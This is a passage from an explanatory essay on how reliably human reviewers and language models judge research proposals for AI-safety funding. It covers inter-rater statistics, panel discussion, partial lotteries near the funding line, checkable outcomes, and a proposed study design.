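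The choice of coefficient matters here too. The ordinary correlation, which gives more weight to extreme scores, was 0.57 between two evaluators but only 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the evaluators' average. The model tended to avoid extreme scores, so it may be a poor guide to the exceptional projects that a fund most wants to find. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) similarly found that models could separate articles that experts recommended from other articles, but struggled to tell levels of quality apart.

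Models also differ in how harshly they score. On the same 33 papers, GPT-5 Pro averaged 5.1 points above the evaluators and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 7.6 points below them. A fund that changed models between rounds would have to rescore its earlier proposals before comparing them with new ones.

Klotzbücher and colleagues recommend using models to supplement human evaluators rather than replace them. They also warn that a model may have seen discussions of these papers in its training data, which is a real possibility because The Unjournal publishes its evaluations. A private set of new proposals would be a better test, and safety funds receive hundreds of proposals every year.

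### A rater that always says yes

In 2026, a forum user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro two questions about papers from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, using a fresh conversation for each paper. The first was whether the work aimed to help reduce existential risks from highly capable AI. The second was whether it aimed to remain relevant for strong superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

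Gemini answered yes to the first question for all of the first ten papers and yes to the second for nine of them, once with caveats. The exception was a paper with a set of test questions about how much models know about themselves and their circumstances. Gemini predicted that a superintelligent AI would answer all of them correctly, which would make the test useless.

A rater that says yes to everything provides no information about which papers are better. Suppose 30% of proposals would reduce existential risk. If a model says yes to every proposal, one that gets a yes still has a 30% chance of helping. If the model instead said yes to 90% of the helpful proposals and 40% of the others, a yes would raise that chance to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.28), or 49%. Kappa also reflects this lack of information, because it corrects for chance agreement. If a person says yes to seven of ten papers and a model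 says yes to all ten, raw agreement is 0.70, but the agreement expected by chance is also 0.70, so kappa is 0.

Ten answers aren't enough to show that Gemini's answer is always yes. If its answer were no for a fifth of such papers, ten yeses in a row would still occur about 11% of the time. Yes may also have been the correct answer for all ten, since most MATS projects presumably aim to make AI safer. A test of whether Gemini can distinguish papers with that aim from papers without it would have to include both kinds, adding ordinary work on image recognition, for example, and would preferably hide where each paper came from.

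Even a perfect score on that test would only show that the model can identify a paper's aims. Gemini's explanations mostly repeated the reasons for the work stated in the papers. Like TERRA's relevance labels, those reasons help sort papers by topic but are weak evidence that the work reduces risk. If a fund screened proposals with this question, applicants could pass by adding a paragraph about superintelligence.

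A better prompt would ask how the project could fail or increase risk, what would happen without it, and how it compares with another proposal. But the model would then have to make a forecast, which would be hard to check.

### Human reviewers who use models

Human reviewers may be becoming less independent, because many now use language models. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured how often reviewers of the same conference or journal paper raise the same problems. Gusev used a model to list the problems in each review and match those that were the same. Overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the number of problems in the review with fewer. If one reviewer raises five problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is 20%.

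At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 one. A third review added, on average, 5.46 problems that the other two had not raised, down from 6.12. Most of what a third reviewer writes is still new, but the change is large for a single year.

Reviews that a detector flagged as likely to contain model-written text overlapped more than unflagged reviews of the same paper. The detector also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished, so a flag doesn't prove that a model supplied the criticisms. To test whether similar wording could explain the gap, Gusev had a model rewrite older reviews while keeping their points. This raised overlap by less than one percentage point, while flagged and unflagged pairs differed by 4.5 points in 2026 and 2027.

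Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have asked a model for ideas and then written the review themselves, which a detector could easily miss. Gusev can't determine how much of the increase this explains.

The scores may have changed less than the criticisms. Gusev cites a randomised trial at ICML in 2026 in which reviewers who were allowed limited use of language models gave almost the same scores as those who were not. This suggests that the models introduced little bias into the average score, but they could still have made reviewers' errors more alike without changing the average.

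Reviewers' use of the same language models can make old and new measures of reliability hard to compare. If kappa at a conference rose from 0.33 to 0.45, reviewers might have become more careful, or more of them might have consulted the same models. Similarly, if a fund adds a model's score to those of five human advisers, and three of them have already consulted that model about the proposal, its output could influence four of the six scores. Nobody seems to have measured how often advisers to safety funds consult models, but a fund could ask them to score each proposal before doing so.

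### Where judgment can be scored

Models can now outperform experts at some research judgments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested, or a human expert in the same role, decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate model always wrote and ran the code, so programming skill had little effect on the result. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one chip and was scored on hidden test data.

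The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. This is strong evidence of good judgment, because the models were scored on how well their plans worked rather than on anyone's opinion of them.

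Jaffe and Sherburn note that their tasks leave out picking problems worth solving, an important part of research judgment. Picking problems is most of what a safety fund does. Other tests come closer to measuring this skill but have less objective outcomes. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose 415 experiments, rank them in advance and forecast the results. The experiments the models ranked first were not clearly better than the ones they had written down first. However, other models judged which experiments had been valuable, and they may have shared the errors of the models being tested. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares models' ideas with the research that people later pursued, and explicitly does not treat a match as proof of merit. A version for AI safety would reward models for predicting what safety researchers will do next, even if most of those researchers make the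 same mistake.

A version of TasteVal for existential risk would have no hidden score. In TasteVal, scoring an attempt usually takes less than ten minutes, and researchers can repeat the same task with different people and models. Nobody can run the next 50 years both with and without an interpretability grant, let alone enough times to measure a small change in the chance of extinction.

A fund could still score forecasts about some of the steps between research and reduced existential risk. For example, it could ask language models and human advisers to forecast which of several interpretability methods will find flaws that another team has hidden in a model, and then run the test. This would show which forecasters are good at predicting technical success, but not which are right about whether developers will use the method or whether it will work on an AI that is trying to hide something.

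TasteVal also gives some idea of how much harder judgment is without a clear measure of success. In a variant of four tasks, the researchers didn't tell the two models they tested how they would score the results. Both models' efficiency fell by half or more, though with only four tasks this could be chance. Both usually made their own tests to replace the missing score. Claude Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real results poorly, which the researchers could tell only because they had those results.

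## What more raters, discussion and lotteries can repair

A fund whose advisers disagree can recruit more of them, which reduces the effect of individual errors, or let them talk to one another, which can correct mistakes about facts. It can also ask them more specific questions to find out what they disagree about, and draw lots between similar proposals near the cut-off to avoid false precision. None of these methods corrects a mistake that every adviser makes.

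### How many raters are enough

Solving the Spearman-Brown formula for the number of raters, k, gives

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

where r is again the reliability of one rating and R is the reliability the fund wants from the average.

| Reliability of one rating | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 36 |
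| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 4 |

Ordinary peer review has a reliability of roughly 0.3, while the NeurIPS reviewers' ratings of likely impact had a reliability of about 0.1. If raters judge existential risk no more consistently than those reviewers judged impact, a fund would need 36 raters per proposal for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.8. At one hour per review, 200 proposals would take 7,200 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person.

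*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) analyses reviews of 48 NIH applications by 412 scientists, with about 26 reviews per application. It estimates that the overall impact score, which matters most for funding, has a reliability of 0.2 with three reviewers and 0.5 with 12. These figures imply a reliability of about 0.08 for a single reviewer, so reaching 0.8 would take 48 reviewers. However, all the applications eventually won funding, half of them only after revision, so their quality probably varied less than usual.

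Even a fairly reliable average may not separate two proposals with similar scores. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that separating them could take 100 or more reviewers per proposal. A fund can save effort by adding raters only where they might change a decision. If three people rate all 200 proposals and seven more rate the 40 closest to the cut-off, the fund needs 880 ratings, compared with 2,000 if ten people rated every proposal.

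### Mistakes that averaging keeps

The Spearman-Brown formula works only if raters' errors are uncorrelated. Suppose the true reduction in risk varies between proposals with a variance of 1. Raters from one school of thought share an error about each proposal, and this error also has a variance of 1. Each rater adds a personal error with a variance of 4. The measured reliability of one rating is then (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 4), or 0.33, because the shared error is counted as a real difference between proposals.

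| Panel | Reliability | Correlation with the true reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 10 raters from one school | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 100 raters from one school | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 5 raters from each of two schools | 0.79 | 0.73 |

If all the raters come from one school of thought, the correlation between their combined ratings and the truth cannot exceed 0.71, however many raters the fund recruits. Ten raters from two schools exceed that limit if the mistakes shared within one school are independent of those shared within the other. They also look slightly less reliable than ten raters from one school, so a fund that chose its panel by reliability would choose the less accurate one. Real schools of thought in AI safety probably have some mistakes in common, which would make the advantage of using two schools smaller.

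Raters' average score can become stable even if they are answering different questions. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* shows that the reliability of a test approaches 1 as the test gets longer, even if its questions measure different things. The same mathematics applies to a growing panel of raters. If half of a large pool of advisers score scientific merit and the other half score risk reduction, a big enough sample will give a very consistent average of the two.

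Reviewers can also agree closely because they use the same shortcut. In the data that Forscher and colleagues analysed, reviewers agreed most about the applicants' qualifications and least about the significance and novelty of the research. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 for significance would take 17 to 21 reviewers. Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers may judge qualifications by counting publications and past grants, which is easy to do consistently but doesn't necessarily identify good science. Advisers to a safety fund could similarly agree because they all favour applicants from well-known laboratories.

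### Discussion and independent scores

Discussion usually brings a group's judgments closer together, as it did in Sempere's group and the Wisconsin panels, but it doesn't necessarily make the decision more reliable. If three reviewers start with scores of 4, 6 and 8 and all settle on 6, their average is unchanged, and a second panel is just as likely to disagree with it.

The two Finnish panels agreed no better after discussion than before it, but discussion does change some decisions. In *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, Bieri, Roser and colleagues (2021) studied 134 applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's main public research funder. Two panel members scored each application, and the panels then met to discuss the 67 that scored in the middle. If the SNSF had relied on the two scores alone, 18 of those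 67 decisions would have been different, but nobody knows whether the meetings changed them for the better.

Reviewers mostly like discussion. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of reviewers, who thought discussion clarified differences of opinion and informed colleagues who had not been assigned the proposal. Some complained that the discussion was unevenly focused and that the unassigned colleagues took little part.

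The best reason for a meeting is that one reviewer may know something the others don't. At NeurIPS in 2021, some committees disagreed because only one of them had noticed a flaw, and a conversation could have settled that. A fund should therefore keep its meetings but record everyone's independent scores first. Otherwise it can't measure reliability or tell who changed their mind. It could also ask for a reason with every changed score. This would help it tell whether advisers lowered their scores because a colleague found an error in the code or because that colleague is famous, in which case the new scores only repeat the colleague's opinion.

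The SNSF follows part of this advice. According to an SNSF factsheet, two referees write independent recommendations before the meeting, and all panel members vote after the discussion without seeing one another's votes. Hiding the votes prevents members from copying a colleague at the last moment, but they have already heard the discussion, so their votes can't replace scores given before it. The chair may ask members to justify a vote that is three or more points from the nearest referee's recommendation, which could discourage dissent.

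### Separate scores for separate questions

An overall score can hide both agreement and disagreement. In this invented example, three reviewers estimate how much a proposal would change existential risk, in parts per million. They agree that its topic is relevant, so the table covers the other three judgments.

| | Chance that the method works | Risk reduction if it works | Increase in risk from side effects | Overall effect |
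|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 50% | 20 | 2 | 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8 |
| Reviewer 2 | 10% | 100 | 2 | 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8 |
| Reviewer 3 | 50% | 20 | 12 | 0.5 × 20 − 12 = −2 |

Reviewers 1 and 2 give the same answer about the overall effect, but for completely different reasons. Reviewers 1 and 3 agree about everything except side effects, which leads them to different answers. A pilot experiment could help settle whether the method works, but not how much harm the side effects would do.

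The fund should also calculate the overall effect from each reviewer's estimates before averaging. The three totals average 4.7. Averaging each column first and then combining the averages, as the survey of 105 research areas did with importance and tractability, would give 11.8. The result is higher because Reviewer 2's large estimate of the benefit is no longer tied to that reviewer's low estimate of the chance of success.

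No experiment seems to have randomly assigned reviewers to score the same grant proposals either on separate criteria or with one overall number. The closest is a test of training by Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), *Grant Peer Review*, in which 75 public health professors scored short descriptions of proposals on the NIH scale. Those who watched a training video agreed more with one another, matched more descriptions to the intended score and spent longer reading the criteria. The video helped experienced reviewers as well as novices. Such training addresses one of the problems observed in the Wisconsin study, where reviewers gave different scores for similar criticisms. But the descriptions had correct scores, which real proposals don't, and reviewers may still disagree about which description fits a proposal.

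Separate criteria alone are not enough. The NIH form already lists significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment separately, and Forscher and colleagues still found very low reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to bring only small improvements. At The Unjournal, an evaluator's general impression of quality moved nearly all of their scores together. A fund could try to weaken this effect by having advisers score every proposal for possible harm before they score any for size of benefit. Even if agreement didn't rise, the fund would know which disagreements to investigate.

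### A lottery near the funding line

When reviewers can't tell which of two proposals is better, a fund can draw lots. Feng Weiwei (2026), writing for the Chinese website ScienceNet, reports that the Research on Research Institute has recorded more than ten funders that use or have tested partial lotteries, with 11 new cases since 2022. The SNSF draws lots only among proposals near the funding line, the point in the ranking where the money runs out.

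After the panel members vote, a statistical model separates each proposal's quality from the harshness of individual members, much as the 2014 NeurIPS model did. It then estimates the probability that each proposal is better than each of the others, and uses these probabilities to calculate an expected rank:

expected rank = 1 + sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better

For example, if a proposal has two rivals, one with a 20% chance of being better and the other with a 50% chance, its expected rank is 1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.7. The model also gives each proposal a 50% credible interval, a range of ranks with an even chance of containing the true one. The provisional funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal the budget can cover. Proposals whose intervals overlap that line enter the draw if there isn't enough money to fund them all.

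Heyard and colleagues applied this rule to fellowship applications from February 2020. The medicine panel had discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. The model put five clearly above the funding line and five clearly below it, leaving the last two places to be drawn by lot among the proposals ranked sixth to ninth. No draw was needed in the humanities, social sciences or biology. In simulations with known true ranks, the model's ranks were typically off by about 1.9 places out of 50, compared with 2.1 for simple averages. The method therefore helps mainly by showing which proposals are too close to separate.

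CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), commissioned by the SNSF, reports the results after two years. On average, 6% of submitted proposals entered the draw, ranging from 0% to 12% across funding schemes. Some panel members believed the share was 25% to 33%. They may have been thinking of panels like one in the social sciences and humanities, where more than half of the average scores were within half a point of the funding line and 29% of the discussed proposals entered the draw.

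CultureBase also compared the outcomes with a ranking by simple averages. In this comparison, 8.2% of all proposals entered the draw: 3.3% that would have been funded outright under simple averages, 3.7% that would have been rejected and 1.2% that would have been tied. If half the proposals in each group won, the draw reversed the result for about 3.5% of all proposals.

That is a small share compared with how often panels disagree. Bieri and colleagues cite studies in which two independent panels disagreed on 17% to 35% of applications. The Swiss draw is smaller partly because the SNSF chose 50% intervals instead of wider ones to limit the use of lotteries, which are controversial. Heyard and colleagues call this a political choice. The draw is also smaller because panel members vote after discussion, which makes their votes more alike. A version of the model corrects for harsh panels, but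 each proposal goes to only one panel, so the model can't detect whether a second panel would have preferred different proposals.

The British Academy's lottery for small research grants is much broader. Its reviewers only check whether an application is good enough, and the roughly 60% that pass enter the draw. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 per round. The academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because it was too early to know how the research had turned out.

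A draw that broad would be risky for AI safety. If one proposal in twenty is far more valuable than the others, even weak evidence about which one it is would be worth using. A harmful proposal could also win, so a fund would have to screen for harm before the draw.

However, a lottery helps test validity because winners and losers differ only by chance, so a fund can follow both groups and estimate what its money achieved. With 20 winners and 20 losers, it could detect only large effects. For example, if ten of the winners and four of the losers each produced a working method, the difference would barely stand out from chance.

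### Research that works and research that people respect

These remedies make raters' answers more consistent or make better use of them. In *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, Ruby (2024) considers whether such answers are right and describes two ways of judging research. People can check whether it achieves something they want, as when someone builds a flying machine and it flies, or whether respected researchers approve of it. Ruby argues that because nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent AI, praise for alignment research is still a prediction that it will help.

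Ruby calls the second way "eigen-evaluation" and compares it to PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, which gives more weight to links from important pages. Researchers gain influence when influential colleagues approve of their work, and their own approval then counts for more. The name comes from eigenvectors, which describe the stable division of influence that this process can reach.

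A small calculation shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a field has two schools. Members of school A give 90% of their approval to their own school and 10% to school B. Members of school B are more open and give 70% to their own school and 30% to school A. If A's share of influence is x, its share in the next round is

0.9x + 0.3(1 − x)

School A's share of influence, x, settles at 0.75 whatever its starting value, because its members praise one another more and the calculation doesn't include the quality of their research.

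Commenters on Ruby's post objected that researchers can also examine the reasons for a claim. If several people multiply 67 by 23 and get different answers, they can find the mistake without asking who is most respected. Ruby accepted the example but doubted that it extended to anything as complicated as alignment research. One commenter replied that alignment needs people to think about the actual problem, and that relying on reputation is a failure, though a common one.

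People found the errors in Sempere's estimate for GovAI by checking it carefully, without relying on anyone's reputation. But checking could not show whether GovAI had raised the chance that AGI goes well by half a percentage point or by five. People have to rely more on those whose judgment they trust when an estimate depends more on such guesses.

Ruby also considers the objection that some safety research already produces visible results, such as ways to steer a model. Ruby answers that these are not the results that ultimately matter, and that their relevance is still a prediction. This is true, but intermediate results can change opinions. Google DeepMind's researchers, for example, decided that sparse autoencoders deserved lower priority based on results from existing models.

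### Outcomes a fund could check

Several things have to happen between a grant and a reduction in existential risk, and a fund can check some of them.

| Outcome | Possible check | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The finding is correct | Another team repeats the experiment | Whether the problem matters |
| The method finds planted faults | One team hides faults in some models and another team looks for them | Whether real faults resemble planted ones |
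| The method resists evasion | Researchers train a model to defeat it | Whether a more capable model could defeat it |
| Developers adopt the method | The fund asks companies and reads their safety reports | Whether it affects what they do |
| The method changes a decision | A company records why it changed or delayed a release | Whether the decision made a catastrophe less likely |

Tests with planted faults also need clean models, since a method that flags every model will find every fault. Suppose a method flags 18 of 20 faulty models and 2 of 20 clean ones. If only 1% of models in real use have such a fault, the method will correctly flag 0.9% of all models and wrongly flag 9.9%, so about 8% of the models it flags will be faulty.

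Adoption is easier to observe but harder to interpret. Developers may ignore a useful method because it is expensive, as seems to have happened with adversarial training for image classifiers. They may also adopt one because it makes their products more capable. If a company used a method to decide whether to release a model, that would be stronger evidence that the method is useful than citations from other researchers, especially if they cite it because its authors are influential.

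These checks become more useful if advisers make forecasts beforehand. A fund could ask each adviser how likely a method is to find at least 15 of 20 planted faults with no more than two false alarms, then score the answers by squared error, where lower is better. If the method succeeds, an adviser who said 80% scores 0.04 and one who said 30% scores 0.49. After a few dozen forecasts, the fund would have some evidence about whose technical judgment to trust.

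### A design for the missing study

A study of how reliably experts judge existential-risk reduction could use 120 recent machine learning papers, 30 each on interpretability, capability evaluations, other safety topics and ordinary machine learning. The ordinary papers would test whether raters can recognise irrelevant work. Because they would also widen the range and make agreement look better, the researchers should report every result with and without them.

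The study would need 40 raters, ten from each of four schools of thought. The schools could be interpretability researchers, people who test models for dangerous capabilities, people who expect an AI takeover and doubt that current methods would prevent it, and machine learning academics who are sceptical of existential risk. Critics of each school should help choose its members, so that the organisers don't just pick their friends to represent every view.

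Each paper would go to three randomly chosen raters from each school. That makes 1,440 ratings, or 36 papers per rater, which is about 18 hours of work each at half an hour per paper. If the true intraclass correlation were 0.1, the 95% interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.14. Raters would see the papers without authors' names, would not choose their papers, and would submit their scores before talking to anyone or consulting a language model.

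| Question about each paper | Answer | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Are the methods sound? | 1 to 9 | Intraclass correlation, for both consistency and absolute agreement |
| Is it relevant to existential risk, under a written definition? | yes or no | Kappa, and how often a second rater repeats a yes |
| How likely is the method to work on a dangerous AI system? | probability | Intraclass correlation |
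| Would the work increase existential risk on balance? | yes, no or can't tell | Kappa, and how often a second rater repeats a yes |
| How large is its effect compared with a reference paper's? | ratio with a 90% interval | Rank correlation, and the typical factor between two raters' answers |
| How much does it reduce existential risk overall? | 1 to 9, with 5 for no effect | Intraclass correlation |

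The ratio would measure only the size of an effect, since raters would answer a separate question about its direction. Each rater would also estimate the probability of each of several threats, including a takeover and an engineered pandemic. The researchers could then test how much of the disagreement comes from beliefs about these threats and how much from beliefs about the research.

The most informative comparison would be between pairs of raters from the same school and pairs from different schools. If overall scores correlated at 0.40 within schools and 0.15 between them, about 25% of the variance would come from opinions that members of a school share with one another but not with outsiders. A fund that recruited raters from only one school would mistake these shared opinions for reliability. The comparison can't detect mistakes that all four schools share.

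Three additions would test the remedies directly. Half the raters, chosen at random, would give the overall score before seeing the other questions, and the rest would give it afterwards, to test whether answering separate questions first increases agreement. All raters would score six papers again two months later to measure how consistent each rater is. Two groups, each with members from all four schools, would separately discuss the same 24 papers and score them again. If discussion corrects errors, the two groups' scores should move closer together.

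To learn something about validity, the researchers would also ask the raters to forecast outcomes for 30 of the safety papers, such as whether a paper's method will find planted faults and whether a leading developer will use it within two years. They could then check whether the raters whom their colleagues most respect forecast best.
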